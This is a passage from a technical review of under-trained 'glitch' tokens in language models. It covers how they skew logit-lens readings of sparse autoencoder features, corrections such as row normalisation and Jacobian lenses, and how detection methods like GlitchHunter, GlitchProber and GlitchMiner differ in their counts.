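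A failure in the 2B model could still reflect its small size, since the first Gemma 2B had far more under-trained tokens than Gemma 7B. The test should therefore include Gemma-2-9B, which Google trained on 8 trillion tokens, giving rare spellings more chances to appear. Neuronpedia lists "CanadaChoose" among the lowest tokens for only one layer-0 feature of Gemma-2-9B, and the other low tokens for that feature are mostly fragments of code and foreign words. "CanadaChoose" closely resembles "EnglishChoose", which Land and Bartolo confirmed as under-trained in Gemma 7B. The larger model may therefore have the same problem with different tokens.

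## Which corrections make logit-based readings more reliable?

In models where under-trained tokens have long unembedding rows, the best correction that needs little computation is probably to centre the rows and then divide each by its length. Masking needs even less computation, but it requires a nearly complete list of the tokens to remove and can hide features that are about those tokens. Testing whole sets of tokens makes a reading depend less on the top ten tokens, and intervening on a feature shows what it does to the output. Newer lenses read earlier layers better but still use the same unembedding matrix. No study seems to have measured how much any of these corrections improves feature labels.

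### Masking known under-trained tokens

The simplest correction is to leave known under-trained tokens out of the ranking and show the next-ranked tokens instead. This takes almost no work once someone has listed those tokens for the model. In the early Pythia study, this was done by hand for several tokens with long rows.

A partial mask works well only if the tokens' scores are independent. The earlier example had 50,000 ordinary tokens and 100 under-trained ones with rows twice as long. If the mask misses 20 of the 100 and the scores are independent, on average fewer than one of those 20 appears in the top ten, although one of them still ranks first about 30% of the time. If their rows instead have a cosine similarity of 0.9 and the feature's shared draw g is 2, about eight of them appear in the top ten.

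Masking also removes tokens that belong on the list. Suppose a Gemma feature responds to eighteenth-century print and raises the logits of tokens spelled with a long s. If those tokens were masked, the list would show the next-highest ones, and a researcher might give the feature a label unrelated to old books. Researchers could miss features for reserved markers, encoding errors or spam phrases in the same way.

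Showing the masked tokens in a separate list is safer than deleting them, because the texts that activate the feature can then help explain why those tokens ranked so high. If the texts are full of old spellings, the feature probably concerns old spellings. But if the same odd tokens top the lists of dozens of unrelated features, the cause is more likely their rows in the unembedding matrix.

### Centring and normalising the rows

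Centring means subtracting the average row ū from every row. By itself, this can't change a feature's ranking, because

(uᵢ − ū) · d = uᵢ · d − ū · d

and the last term is the same for every token. Normalising means dividing each row by its length, so that only its angle to the feature matters. This can change the ranking, and the result depends on whether the rows were centred first.

Suppose the feature direction is (1, 0), so that a token's score is simply the first number in its row, and the average row over the whole vocabulary is (1, 2). Here are three tokens from that vocabulary:

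| Token | Row | Raw score | Centred | Normalised | Centred, then normalised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| under-trained token | (4, −2) | 4 | 3 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| " mat" | (3, 2) | 3 | 2 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| " sofa" | (1.8, 2.6) | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.80 |

Centring alone lowers every score by 1 and leaves the order unchanged. Normalising alone narrows the under-trained token's lead but still ranks it first. Much of the length of the two ordinary rows comes from the average row, so dividing by the full length penalises them for a component that most tokens share. Centring first removes that component, and normalising then ranks the under-trained token last.

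The correlation of 0.73 that Yamagiwa and colleagues found in the smallest GPT-2, between a row's length and how much of it lies within an attention head's directions, was for untreated rows. They also measured it after each treatment:

| Treatment of the rows | Average rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| none | 0.731 |
| centred | 0.612 |
| normalised | −0.385 |
| centred, then normalised | −0.146 |

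Centring and then normalising brings the correlation closest to zero, the point at which long rows have no advantage or disadvantage, though the results vary a good deal between heads. Centring alone makes a difference here because a row's score for a head is the length of the part of the row that lies within the head's directions, not a single dot product like a feature's score.

Centring the rows before normalising them also preserves information about how likely the model is to output each token. In GPT-2, the token's built-in prediction bias, uᵢ · β, reflects this information. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that the bias values still correlated strongly with the originals when they centred the rows first, whereas normalising alone left almost no correlation.

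The algebra suggests why. The average row points partly away from β (cosine −0.431), so ū · β lowers every token's bias by the same amount. Dividing by the row's length makes this reduction smaller for long rows, which offsets the more negative bias they tend to have.

These results support centring before normalising, but they don't show that it makes the token lists easier to interpret. Yamagiwa and colleagues used a token's low output probability as a proxy for being hard to interpret. They did not test whether people or labelling models could interpret the corrected lists better.

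Normalising should also reduce the problem of tokens that move as a group. In the earlier example of 100 double-length rows with a cosine similarity of 0.9, the group filled most of one list for about one feature in eight. If all rows have the same length, that falls to about one in 2,000. The rows are still just as similar to one another, but the group needs a much larger shared draw to exceed the highest score among 50,000 ordinary tokens.

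A normalised score no longer gives the change in a token's logit, so a researcher who wants to predict the effect of steering still needs the raw scores.

Centring and then normalising the rows can also create a new distortion in models whose unused rows are very short, as those of GPT-OSS's reserved entries probably are. Centring turns a row near zero into roughly −ū, the negative of the average row, and normalising scales it to unit length, so all the unused tokens end up pointing in roughly the same direction. A feature that points away from the average row would then rank them near the top, even though it hardly changes their logits. In such a model, keeping the raw scores or masking the very short rows first would be better.

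Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, tried a more drastic correction for the opposite problem. When they read vectors representing whole texts through the logit lens, common, uninformative words filled the lists. They used the singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix to remove the parts of each vector that lay along the matrix's strongest and weakest singular directions. This improved results on a text-embedding benchmark by up to 14.1%.

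Applying the same filter to features might stop old spellings from rising together in Gemma-2-2B, where they dominate the strongest pattern. It would also erase any real effect a feature has along the direction it removes. In the Qwen, Llama and Mistral models that Wu and colleagues tested, the removed directions affected the logits of common tokens more than those of rare ones, so there is less reason to expect the filter to help with under-trained tokens in those models.

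### Testing whole sets of tokens

In *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, Bloom and Lin also proposed token set enrichment analysis, a test that uses a feature's whole ranking of tokens by logit weight. They adapted it from a method biologists use to test whether a group of related genes is unusually active. The researcher first chooses sets of tokens, such as all tokens in capital letters or all verbs ending in "-ing". For each set, the test goes down the ranking from the highest weight to the lowest, raising a running sum for each token in the set and lowering it for every other token. A high peak means that members of the set are concentrated near the top.

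A few extreme tokens barely affect this sum. In the usual version of the test, each step up is 1 divided by the size of the set, and each step down is 1 divided by the number of other tokens. Bloom and Lin's set of all-capital tokens has 2,775 of GPT-2's 50,257 entries. If 100 under-trained tokens ranked first, the sum would fall by 100/47,482, or about 0.002. If all the all-capital tokens came next, the sum would then peak at 0.998. The set would get an almost perfect score even though the top ten tokens were all under-trained.

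Bloom and Lin applied the test to 5,000 features from layer 8 of the smallest GPT-2. The test led them to look past the misleading top tokens of feature 89. Feature 5382 had the largest score, for verbs ending in "-ing", which agreed with its top tokens.

A high score doesn't prove that the set is the right description of a feature. Feature 18006 scored well for both past-tense verbs and past participles, because many English verbs have the same form for both. Feature 2896 scored well for boys' names, but closer inspection showed that it wasn't mainly a name feature. The sets can also be wrong. The software that sorted the verbs counted " Viking", "Ring" and "String" as "-ing" verbs. Because Bloom and Lin did not calculate how often such scores would arise by chance, their results are best treated as leads to follow up.

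The test's main limitation is that it can find only sets someone thought to include. A feature that promotes five particular surnames might go unnoticed if the only relevant set is "starts with a capital letter".

Researchers could also usefully score each feature against a set of known under-trained tokens. A high score would warn them that these tokens may be crowding the top-ten list, without removing any of them. It would not show whether the feature concerns those tokens, because a direction shared by their unembedding rows would produce the same score.

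### Intervening on the feature

A token list predicts how a feature affects the output, which researchers can test by changing the feature while the model runs. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, ran this test on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They started with features whose top ten tokens had similar spellings and embeddings, and whose scores were concentrated on a few tokens. For 100 such features in each layer they tested, they ran the model on the text that activated the feature most, set the feature's activation to zero and measured the change in the logit of its top token.

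The control was to remove a feature of matched size that was active at the same position but had failed the selection test. Removing the selected feature changed the logit more than removing the control did in 88–100% of pairs. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for selected features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for controls. This is good evidence that a coherent token list usually describes a real effect, even after the remaining layers have processed the change.

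When the top token is under-trained, the check should measure probabilities or the text the model writes, not only the change in logit. As the earlier example showed, a feature can add 5 to such a token's logit without giving it a realistic chance of appearing.

Requiring similar embeddings could also select the wrong features, because the embeddings of under-trained tokens resemble one another. The old spellings in Gemma would score well on embedding similarity. The spelling requirement would help exclude unrelated strings such as "RandomRedditor" and "wcsstore".

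On average across layers, only 24% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B passed the selection test. These shares depend on the cut-offs, which Liu and Deng set at the median of a chosen layer. Even so, many features may have no coherent token list to recover, perhaps because they mainly affect which earlier words the model attends to.

Experiments with function vectors support this. A function vector is the average difference between a model's hidden states with and without worked examples of a task in the prompt. Adding it to a hidden state can make the model do the task, such as giving the plural of a word, without examples. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested 12 tasks on six models and found function vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy but had incoherent token lists. Function vectors are not SAE features, so the result doesn't carry over directly. But it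 shows that a direction can reliably control the output without having a readable list, so an unreadable list is not always caused by under-trained tokens.

Interventions take more work than the other checks because the researcher has to run the model with and without the change, on several prompts for each feature. They can also miss effects that appear only in contexts those prompts don't cover.

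### Tuned and Jacobian lenses

The logit lens skips all the remaining layers of the model. Fitted lenses replace those layers with an approximation estimated from a sample of text. The tuned lens, from 2023, uses a matrix A and a constant vector b for each layer:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b)

Training adjusts A and b so that the lens's probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible.

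Early-layer readings from the tuned lens consist mostly of very common tokens. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) found that the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the lens's top predictions at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. They conclude that models first make frequency-based predictions and refine them in later layers, and they report additional tests of the lens to support this conclusion.

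Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the tuned lens's matrix A had almost no effect in the early layers of the models they studied. Nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens in those layers came from the bias b. Since b is the same for every input, the common words in the tuned lens's early-layer readings might come largely from the lens rather than the model.

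Adding a feature d to the hidden state h changes Ah + b by Ad, so the feature's logit weights are uᵢ · (Ad). These weights don't depend on b, so even if b favours common tokens over rare ones, it doesn't affect the feature's token list.

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced, estimates how a small change in a hidden state affects the model's last layer. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each output value changes when each input value changes slightly. The lens averages these matrices over many texts and positions:

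J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t, for every position t′ at or after t

It then replaces the remaining layers with J:

Lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(Jh))

"Norm" is the model's usual normalisation. If J changes nothing, this is the ordinary logit lens. Because J includes effects on later positions, the lens can pick up both the next word and words the model may use later.

The Jacobian lens reveals intermediate steps better than the logit lens or the tuned lens. On one Claude Sonnet 4.5 prompt that required two steps of reasoning, it showed "color", then "Mars", then the answer, "red". In the earlier layers, the logit lens produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens mostly skipped to "red".

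Gurnee and colleagues tested all three lenses on six groups of prompts with known intermediate words, and the Jacobian lens recovered those words best in every group. On the prompts with several reasoning steps, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate word changed the model's output about twice as much as removing either other lens's direction. Its readings of roughly the first third of the model's layers were still mostly noise. According to *U-Space* (2026), a later variant, the R-Lens, reads the earlier layers more cleanly.

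This improvement doesn't remove the problem with under-trained tokens. Under the Jacobian lens, a feature's logit weights are uᵢ · (Jd), so each score still depends on the token's unembedding row uᵢ. Long rows can still produce extreme scores, and nearly identical rows still produce nearly identical ones. J might happen to shrink the direction that under-trained rows share, but its definition doesn't require it to. Masking, centring and normalising can therefore help with fitted lenses too.

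*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reads directions through the Jacobian lens in two ways. The first ranks the vocabulary by each token's score, so under-trained tokens can crowd this list too. The second looks for a small set of token directions that add up to roughly the direction of interest. This method should handle similar tokens better, because once it has used one of several nearly parallel directions, the others add little. A group of under-trained tokens might then take one or two places on the list instead of ten.

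The Jacobian lens has its own selection bias. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and Liu, 2026) shows that the lens favours features that later layers amplify consistently. If a feature raises a word's logit in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, the effects cancel in the average, so the word scores near zero even though the feature affects it every time.

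### How the fitting text changes the top token

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, found that the words a Jacobian lens gives for a hidden state can depend much more on the language of the text used to fit it than on the particular sample. They compared lenses fitted on English and Chinese web text, using the same hidden states from 80 prompts. On Qwen3.5-9B, the two lenses' top tokens differed for 51–80% of prompts, depending on the layer. On Ministral-3-8B they differed for 64–100%, whereas two lenses fitted on different samples of the same language differed for only 1–10%.

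In one example, a Chinese prompt asks for the capital of the UK. The English lens gives "London" and the Chinese lens gives its Chinese equivalent, "伦敦". An English word in a reading is therefore weak evidence that the model is working in English at that layer. He et al. varied only the language of the text, so it is unknown whether adding old books or spam pages would move under-trained tokens up or down the list.

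To compare such readings, they developed Sparse Readout Prism (SRP), which explains a token's score through features that many tokens share. SRP trains a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the unembedding matrix instead of on hidden states. It centres and normalises each row, splits it into a few features and then restores the original length:

uᵢ = ū + zᵢ₁f₁ + zᵢ₂f₂ + … + rᵢ

Each f is a feature direction, each z is the amount of that feature in the row, and rᵢ is the part the features don't explain. Taking the dot product of both sides with the vector that the lens passes to the unembedding matrix splits the token's score in the same way. The ū term cancels when one token's score is subtracted from another's.

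For example, after "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens on Qwen3.5-2B scored "bug" 20.37 higher than "insect". The SRP features contributed 20.43 to this difference, and the unexplained part contributed −0.06. The largest contributions came from features related to software defects.

He and colleagues tested SRP on 8,009 score differences from six models. A reconstruction counted as successful if it favoured the right token and was off by less than half of the true difference. SRP succeeded in 72–81% of cases, depending on the model, which was 8.9 to 17.3 percentage points more than the best simpler method. The test did not measure whether SRP's explanations lead to better feature labels.

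SRP also showed that the English and Chinese lenses often agreed more than their top tokens suggested. At layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, the top tokens differed for 51% of prompts, but the same SRP feature contributed most in both lenses for 75%. In the example about the UK, one feature dominated the scores of both "London" and "伦敦".

SRP might help with under-trained tokens in a similar way. If their rows share a direction, SRP could represent it as one feature, and a researcher would see one large contribution from that feature instead of ten odd strings. This would keep the evidence that masking removes. He and colleagues did not test this use, and a good fit to the rows doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. For a small Gemma 4 model, SRP captured most of the variation in the rows, but replacing the real matrix with its reconstruction preserved the model's top token in only 33% of cases.

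Fitting SRP took 6 to 12 hours on one data-centre GPU. Fitting a Jacobian lens for Qwen3.5-9B took about 11 hours with 100 texts and would take roughly 110 with the 1,000 that Gurnee and colleagues used. Each method only needs to be fitted once per model, but fitting takes much more compute than masking or normalising rows.

### Do corrected lists lead to better labels?

No one seems to have directly measured which corrections make logit-based readings more reliable. Bloom and Lin suggested giving set enrichment results to the language models that write feature labels, but left measuring the benefit to future work.

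A direct test would give a labelling model the same example texts for each feature, along with a raw, masked or normalised token list. Researchers would score each label on how well it predicts which new texts activate the feature and what the model writes when the feature is amplified. The sample should include features that really concern rare tokens, because masking can hide those features and a test without them would overstate its benefit. Correction would probably help most in models like GPT-2, where many under-trained tokens have long rows, and for features with only a weak direct effect on the output.

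## How are under-trained tokens found, and how many are there?

Researchers usually find under-trained tokens by ranking a vocabulary by how untrained each token's vector looks, then asking the model to repeat the highest-ranked tokens. With this method, Land and Bartolo typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of a vocabulary as severely under-trained. Other teams report that models fail on up to 20% of a vocabulary. The estimates differ mostly because teams define failure differently, and the broader definitions include many tokens that are common in ordinary text.

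### Checking, scoring and testing

Land and Bartolo's first step uses only the tokenizer. They convert each token to its string, run the string back through the tokenizer and check whether the same token comes out. If it doesn't, the token is unreachable. Tokens that hold only part of a character have no string of their own, so the check doesn't work for them. Land and Bartolo list both groups separately and leave them out of the next two steps, because they can't reliably put these tokens into a test prompt.

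This check finds tokenizer faults, which don't always indicate under-training. In OLMo v1.7, it flags over 200 combinations of spaces and line breaks, many of which did occur in training. In StableLM2, it missed old tokens for multi-digit numbers whose vectors looked untrained. The tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so these tokens should have been unreachable, but a configuration error let them pass the check.

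The second step gives every remaining token a score, and a low score means that the token looks untrained. If the model has separate input and output matrices, the score is the length of the input embedding, |eₜ|, because unseen tokens usually keep short ones. If the embeddings are tied, the score measures how closely a token's row follows the direction that unused rows share. Land and Bartolo pick a set R of tokens that are almost certainly unused, such as reserved placeholders or bytes that never occur in valid text, and average their rows:

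u_ref = (1/|R|) Σ uᵣ, over all r in R

The score is the row's cosine distance from this average, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them.

Suppose the known unused rows are (3, 1) and (1, 3), so their average is (2, 2). A token with the row (4, 3) has a cosine distance of 0.01 from that average and looks untrained, while a token with the row (3, −4) has a distance of 1.14 and doesn't. Both rows have a length of 5, so length alone couldn't distinguish them.

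Land and Bartolo also tried centring the rows first, or removing the strongest direction they all share, in case a component common to the whole vocabulary was hiding the signal. Neither helped consistently. In Gemma 7B, the three versions of the score led to between 797 and 802 confirmed tokens. In Gemma 2B, the counts were 3,161 with the plain version, 3,310 with centring and 2,889 with the shared direction removed.

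These scores all come from the weights alone, but the third step tests the model's behaviour. Land and Bartolo take the 2% of tokens with the lowest scores and try each one in three prompts written for base models. The first prompt describes a device that repeats its input and shows it repeating the token about twenty times. The second asks an assistant what the token means, after an example in which the assistant begins its answer by repeating a nonsense word. The third prompt consists mostly of the token repeated many times.

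After each prompt the model writes three tokens at temperature 0, and Land and Bartolo record the probability of the tested token at each position. This gives nine probabilities, P(k, j) for prompt k and position j. They confirm the token as under-trained if even the highest is below 1%:

max P(k, j) < 0.01

This standard is strict enough that a token doesn't count as under-trained if the model gives it a 5% chance after twenty demonstrations, even though something is clearly wrong. The test can also flag tokens that are well trained as inputs. Some models are so biased toward English that they translate a foreign word instead of copying it, and models never learn to output the marker that opens a text.

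### The check on OLMo

To see how many tokens the 2% cut-off misses, Land and Bartolo ran the repetition test on 49,575 tokens of OLMo v1.7, nearly its whole vocabulary, and 191 failed. Of these, 175 were among the 993 most suspicious candidates, which the cut-off selects. The cut-off therefore misses 16 failures but finds about 92% of them with 2% of the tests.

Land and Bartolo's main table gives 178 for OLMo instead of 175. The difference has no practical importance and probably comes from different ways of picking candidates, since their comparison of scores gives 175 for the length of the input embedding and 178 for cosine distance between centred rows.

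The check shows that the score predicts the test well, but not that the test catches every under-trained token, and its strict threshold must miss some. The cut-off may also miss more in other models. About 18% of the candidates failed the test in OLMo, compared with 83% in Qwen1.5 32B and 62% in Gemma 2B. When most candidates fail, many more tokens just beyond the cut-off would probably fail too, so the counts for these two models are best read as minimums.

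### Clusters in embedding space

Three other methods rely on different signs that a token is abnormal. Their published scores are hard to compare because each team made its own list of true glitch tokens.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, count a token as a glitch token if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or give its length. They noticed that such tokens tend to lie near one another among the input embeddings, and built a search method called GlitchHunter on this. It works in rounds:

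1. Link every token to its 50 nearest neighbours, with stronger links for closer ones.
2. Split the resulting network into clusters of closely linked tokens.
3. Test a random 5% of each cluster, and drop the clusters where too few of the sampled tokens fail.
4. Rebuild the network from the tokens that are left, and stop when a round drops nothing.

The GlitchHunter team tested its method on eight open models with up to 13 billion parameters. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are on the team's list of glitch tokens, and recall is the share of that list that the method finds.

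| Method | Average precision | Average recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| pick half the vocabulary at random | 3.2% | 39.3% |
| the same, then remove common English words | 7.3% | 30.5% |
| k-means, keeping the cluster nearest the centre | 30.1% | 24.4% |
| GlitchHunter | 99.4% | 63.2% |

GlitchHunter took 41 to 124 minutes per model, compared with 237 to 644 minutes for testing every token, and used about a quarter as many tokens of text. It produced false positives only in ChatGLM2-6B, where about 4.5% of the flagged tokens were normal. Li and colleagues attribute these to the model's vocabulary, which is half the size of its predecessor's and, they say, more densely packed. This seems backwards, since fewer tokens in a space with the same number of dimensions should be further apart.

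The table gives a recall of 39% for a random half of the vocabulary, although such a sample should contain about half of the glitch tokens. The lists of true glitch tokens may therefore include entries that the methods could not have picked. If so, GlitchHunter's real recall is higher than 63%.

### Signs inside the model

In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked at what happens in a model's layers when it reads a glitch token. They asked Llama-2-7b-chat to repeat each of its 32,000 tokens, and it got 6,425 wrong. They then compared the attention patterns and MLP values for these tokens with those for an equal number of randomly chosen normal tokens. Attention patterns are the weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier position in the text, and the MLP is the part of each layer that processes every position separately.

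For normal tokens, the attention weights were mostly low and smoothly distributed, and the MLP values formed a compact group. For glitch tokens, both were much more scattered. The difference was largest in the later layers, from 19 to 31. Qwen-7B-Chat also showed a clear difference. In the example that Zhang and colleagues plot, its attention weights were mainly between 0 and 0.2 for normal tokens and between 0.8 and 1 for glitch tokens.

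These differences are useful for detection, but they don't show what causes the failures. Zhang and colleagues chose the normal tokens at random and didn't match them for rarity or type, so some of the gap could come from the differences between ordinary words and strings of punctuation or word fragments.

GlitchProber, a detection tool, runs the repetition test on a random 10% of the vocabulary and records the model's internal values for each token. It compresses these values to 75 numbers per token and trains a simple classifier on them. The classifier then sorts the remaining 90%, which requires one pass through the model per token, whereas the repetition test requires the model to write a full answer. Finally, the tool runs the repetition test on every token the classifier flagged.

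| Average over five models | Precision | Recall | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| testing every token | 100% | 100% | 1,610 min |
| GlitchHunter | 100% | 26.5% | 473 min |
| GlitchProber | 100% | 64.5% | 89 min |

The perfect precision is guaranteed, because the final step keeps only tokens that fail the test that defines a glitch token. The classifier alone makes many mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues removed the final step in a separate experiment, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.86 to 0.52. Their abstract gives 0.86 as the headline result, but the method averages 0.78 in the main comparison with GlitchHunter. It also needs a lot of memory, 83 to 131 GB for these fairly small models.

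A method's recall depends heavily on whose list of true glitch tokens it is measured against. GlitchHunter's recall is much lower against Zhang and colleagues' list than in its own evaluation. On Llama-2-7b-chat it found more tokens than before, 1,955 compared with about 1,494, but Zhang and colleagues' list is around three times as long as the one used in GlitchHunter's evaluation.

### Searching for uncertainty

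Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, start from the idea that a model should be unsure what to write when it has to repeat a token it barely knows. They measure this uncertainty with the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token:

H(t) = −Σ p(v) log p(v), over all tokens v in the vocabulary

The entropy is about 6.9 if the model spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 tokens, and about 0.06 if it puts 99% on one token and 1% on another.

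Computing the entropy for the whole vocabulary would take as long as testing it, so GlitchMiner estimates it from the gradient g, which gives the direction in which the entropy rises fastest. Starting from a token c, the estimate for a nearby token t is

Ĥ(t) = H(c) + g · (eₜ − e_c)

For example, if H(c) is 5, the gradient is (2, −1) and the neighbour's embedding differs by (0.1, −0.2), the estimate is 5 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 5.4. GlitchMiner estimates the entropy of the 32 nearest neighbours, runs the repetition test on the eight with the highest estimates, and continues from the one with the highest actual entropy. The estimate is accurate only for nearby tokens, and the search worked much worse when Wu and colleagues let it move anywhere in the vocabulary.

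They count a token as a glitch token only if the model's first choice is wrong in all three of their repetition prompts. This is stricter than Zhang and colleagues' single prompt but looser than Land and Bartolo's 1% threshold. They then compared how many glitch tokens each method finds within a fixed number of tests:

| Model | Land and Bartolo's score, 1,000 / 2,000 tests | GlitchMiner, 1,000 / 2,000 tests |
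| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 100 / 186 | 319 / 532 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 664 / 935 | 568 / 1,164 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1,000 / 1,893 | 1,000 / 1,839 |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | 623 / 983 | 775 / 1,089 |
| average of ten models | 554 / 886 | 612 / 980 |

GlitchMiner finds about 10% more glitch tokens on average, and finds fewer in only two of the twenty comparisons. Even so, about half of its 2,000 tests are of normal tokens. The number of tests also leaves out the computation needed for gradients, whereas Land and Bartolo's score needs almost no computation. Wu and colleagues describe that score as the length of the embedding, which is the version for untied models. If they also used it for Gemma, whose embeddings are tied, they didn't compare GlitchMiner with the best version of the score.

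The largest difference is in Llama-2-7B-chat, where GlitchMiner found almost three times as many glitch tokens. Therefore, many tokens that the model can't repeat must have embeddings of fairly normal length. Either embedding length misses many under-trained tokens in this model, or these tokens fail for some other reason.

GlitchHunter found an average of only 83 glitch tokens in 2,000 tests. The stricter definition partly explains the low count, but the limit of 2,000 tests probably matters too. Testing 5% of every cluster in Llama 3.1's vocabulary of 128,256 entries takes more than 6,400 tests in the first round alone.

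Entropy can also miss tokens that a model misreads confidently, because the model's entropy would be low. ChatGPT may have made this kind of mistake when it returned "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp". In their 2024 preprint, Wu and colleagues report that glitch tokens had higher average entropy than normal ones in all ten models, but the models could still have misread many glitch tokens confidently.

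### Why the counts differ so much

The highest counts come from GlitchQuiz, which Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) introduced in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*. They report that it detects glitch tokens better than earlier methods. The version used for *GlitchPatch* has the same three tasks as Li and colleagues' test, and it classes a token as a glitch token if the model fails any one of them. Because it tests every vocabulary entry, it has no false positives by its own definition, but how meaningful its results are depends on that definition.

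Several teams have tested the same or closely related models, so it is possible to see how much the test matters:

| Test | Llama 2 7B (32,000 entries) | Llama 3 or 3.1 8B (128,256 entries) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| below 1% in all three prompts, top 2% only (Land and Bartolo) | 20 | 556 |
| wrong first choice in all three prompts, 2,000 tokens tested (Wu and colleagues) | at least 532 | at least 1,164 |
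| failure in any of three tasks, with examples (Li and colleagues) | about 1,800–2,300 | – |
| failure in one repetition prompt (Zhang and colleagues) | 6,425 | – |
| failure in repetition (Tang and colleagues) | – | 11,733 |
| failure in any of three tasks (Tang and colleagues) | – | 22,026 |

The range for Li and colleagues is an estimate from their precision and recall figures. The models also aren't identical, since most of the teams used chat versions and Land and Bartolo's prompts suit base models. But no plausible difference between a base model and its chat version would explain why one count is 20 bad tokens and another is 6,425.

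The choice of tasks accounts for a fairly small part of the gap. Across the ten models in *GlitchPatch*, 265,098 tokens failed at least one task. Leaving out the length task reduces the count to 207,604, and counting only repetition reduces it to 146,079. Repetition failures alone still make up between 6.8% and 9.6% of each vocabulary, around ten times the top of Land and Bartolo's usual range.

The rest must come mainly from how each team prompts the model and scores its answer. Land and Bartolo show the model the token many times and accept even a 1% chance of the right answer. Tang and colleagues ask once and require an exact match, byte for byte. Models often drop the space at the start of a token after a quotation mark, even when the token is normal, and an exact match counts this as a failure. Tang and colleagues also include tokens that hold only part of a character, which Land and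 Bartolo leave out. Land and Bartolo test only 2% of the vocabulary, so they could never report more than 2%, though the full run on OLMo suggests that this limit matters only for models with many bad tokens.

The wording of a prompt can matter more than the number of tasks. Zhang and colleagues found about three times as many failures in Llama-2-7b-chat with a single repetition prompt as Li and colleagues found with three tasks combined. Li and colleagues' prompts included several solved examples and the opening words of the answer, which left the model far fewer ways to fail.

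Li and colleagues' own data are the best evidence that the broad tests measure something other than under-training. In three collections of instructions and chatbot conversations, their glitch tokens made up, on average, between 2.1% and 3.4% of all the tokens in each collection. In one collection of about 272 million tokens, Llama-2-7b-chat's glitch tokens occurred 3.1 million times, an average of well over a thousand times each. A few very common tokens may account for most of this, but common tokens shouldn't be on a list of under-trained ones.

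Some of the failures clearly have other causes. Li and colleagues recorded GPT-4's refusal to repeat a slur as a symptom of a glitch token. In GPT-3.5, about 80% of the failures in the repetition task involved strings made entirely of punctuation and other symbols, many of which look like ordinary pieces of code. The lists of glitch tokens also differ a lot between related models. Llama-2-7b-chat and its 13-billion-parameter version have the same vocabulary, but Li and colleagues put the overlap between their lists at only about a third. If rarity in training were the main cause, the overlap should be much larger.

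Land and Bartolo's range of 0.1% to 1% is therefore the best available estimate of how many tokens are severely under-trained, although some models fall outside it. They confirmed only 0.02% of the vocabulary in GPT-NeoX 20B, but at least 1.2% in Gemma 2B and 1.6% in Qwen1.5 32B. The higher glitch rates are useful instead to people who need to know how often a model gets a string wrong for any reason, such as someone building a system that has to copy product codes exactly.

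### Is miscounting letters a tokenizer fault?

Tang and colleagues argue that particular tokens cause most failures on the length task, because models pass it on at least 80% of the tokens in every vocabulary. If models were bad at counting characters in general, they would fail far more often.

This argument is weaker than it looks because many tokens are short, and a model can easily count the letters in "cat" correctly but miscount those in a fourteen-letter word, even if nothing is wrong with the longer word's token. A high pass rate shows that models can count the letters in some tokens, but it doesn't explain why they miscount others.

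A comparison of large and small models from the same family says more. If a failure comes from the vocabulary and the training text, a larger model with the same vocabulary should have nearly as many of them. If it comes from limited ability, the larger model should have far fewer. The table splits Tang and colleagues' counts into groups that don't overlap:

| Failure | Llama-3.1 8B → 70B | Gemma 4 E4B → 31B |
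| --- | --- | --- |
| repetition | 11,733 → 10,049 (−14%) | 23,464 → 21,740 (−7%) |
| spelling, but not repetition | 4,846 → 3,439 (−29%) | 11,688 → 7,820 (−33%) |
| length only | 5,447 → 2,390 (−56%) | 13,135 → 6,485 (−51%) |

In both families, the larger model has about half as many length-only failures but nearly as many repetition failures. This suggests that length-only failures depend a good deal on the model's ability, and that the length task is the worst of the three for finding faulty tokens. But larger models may also learn more from a few appearances of a rare token. Land and Bartolo's strict repetition test confirmed only a quarter as many tokens in Gemma 7B as in Gemma 2B.

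Tokenization still plays a part, since a model doesn't receive the individual letters in a token. But that applies to every long token, including the most common ones, so it doesn't mean that a developer chose a bad vocabulary entry or that the token appeared too rarely in training.

Researchers could settle this directly with OLMo, where they can look up how often each token occurred in training. They could compare common and rare tokens with the same number of letters. If the failure rate rises with the number of letters and hardly changes with rarity, the length task is measuring the model's ability to count. If rare tokens fail much more often than common ones of the same length, Tang and colleagues are right to include the task. Giving the model the same text as smaller tokens fixes most of the failures in *GlitchPatch*, but it wouldn't settle the question, because smaller pieces probably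 make the letters in any word easier to count.

### Testing models without access to their weights

Researchers can't measure a closed model's vectors, gradients or internal values. They can still ask it to repeat strings, but the main problem is knowing which strings to try.

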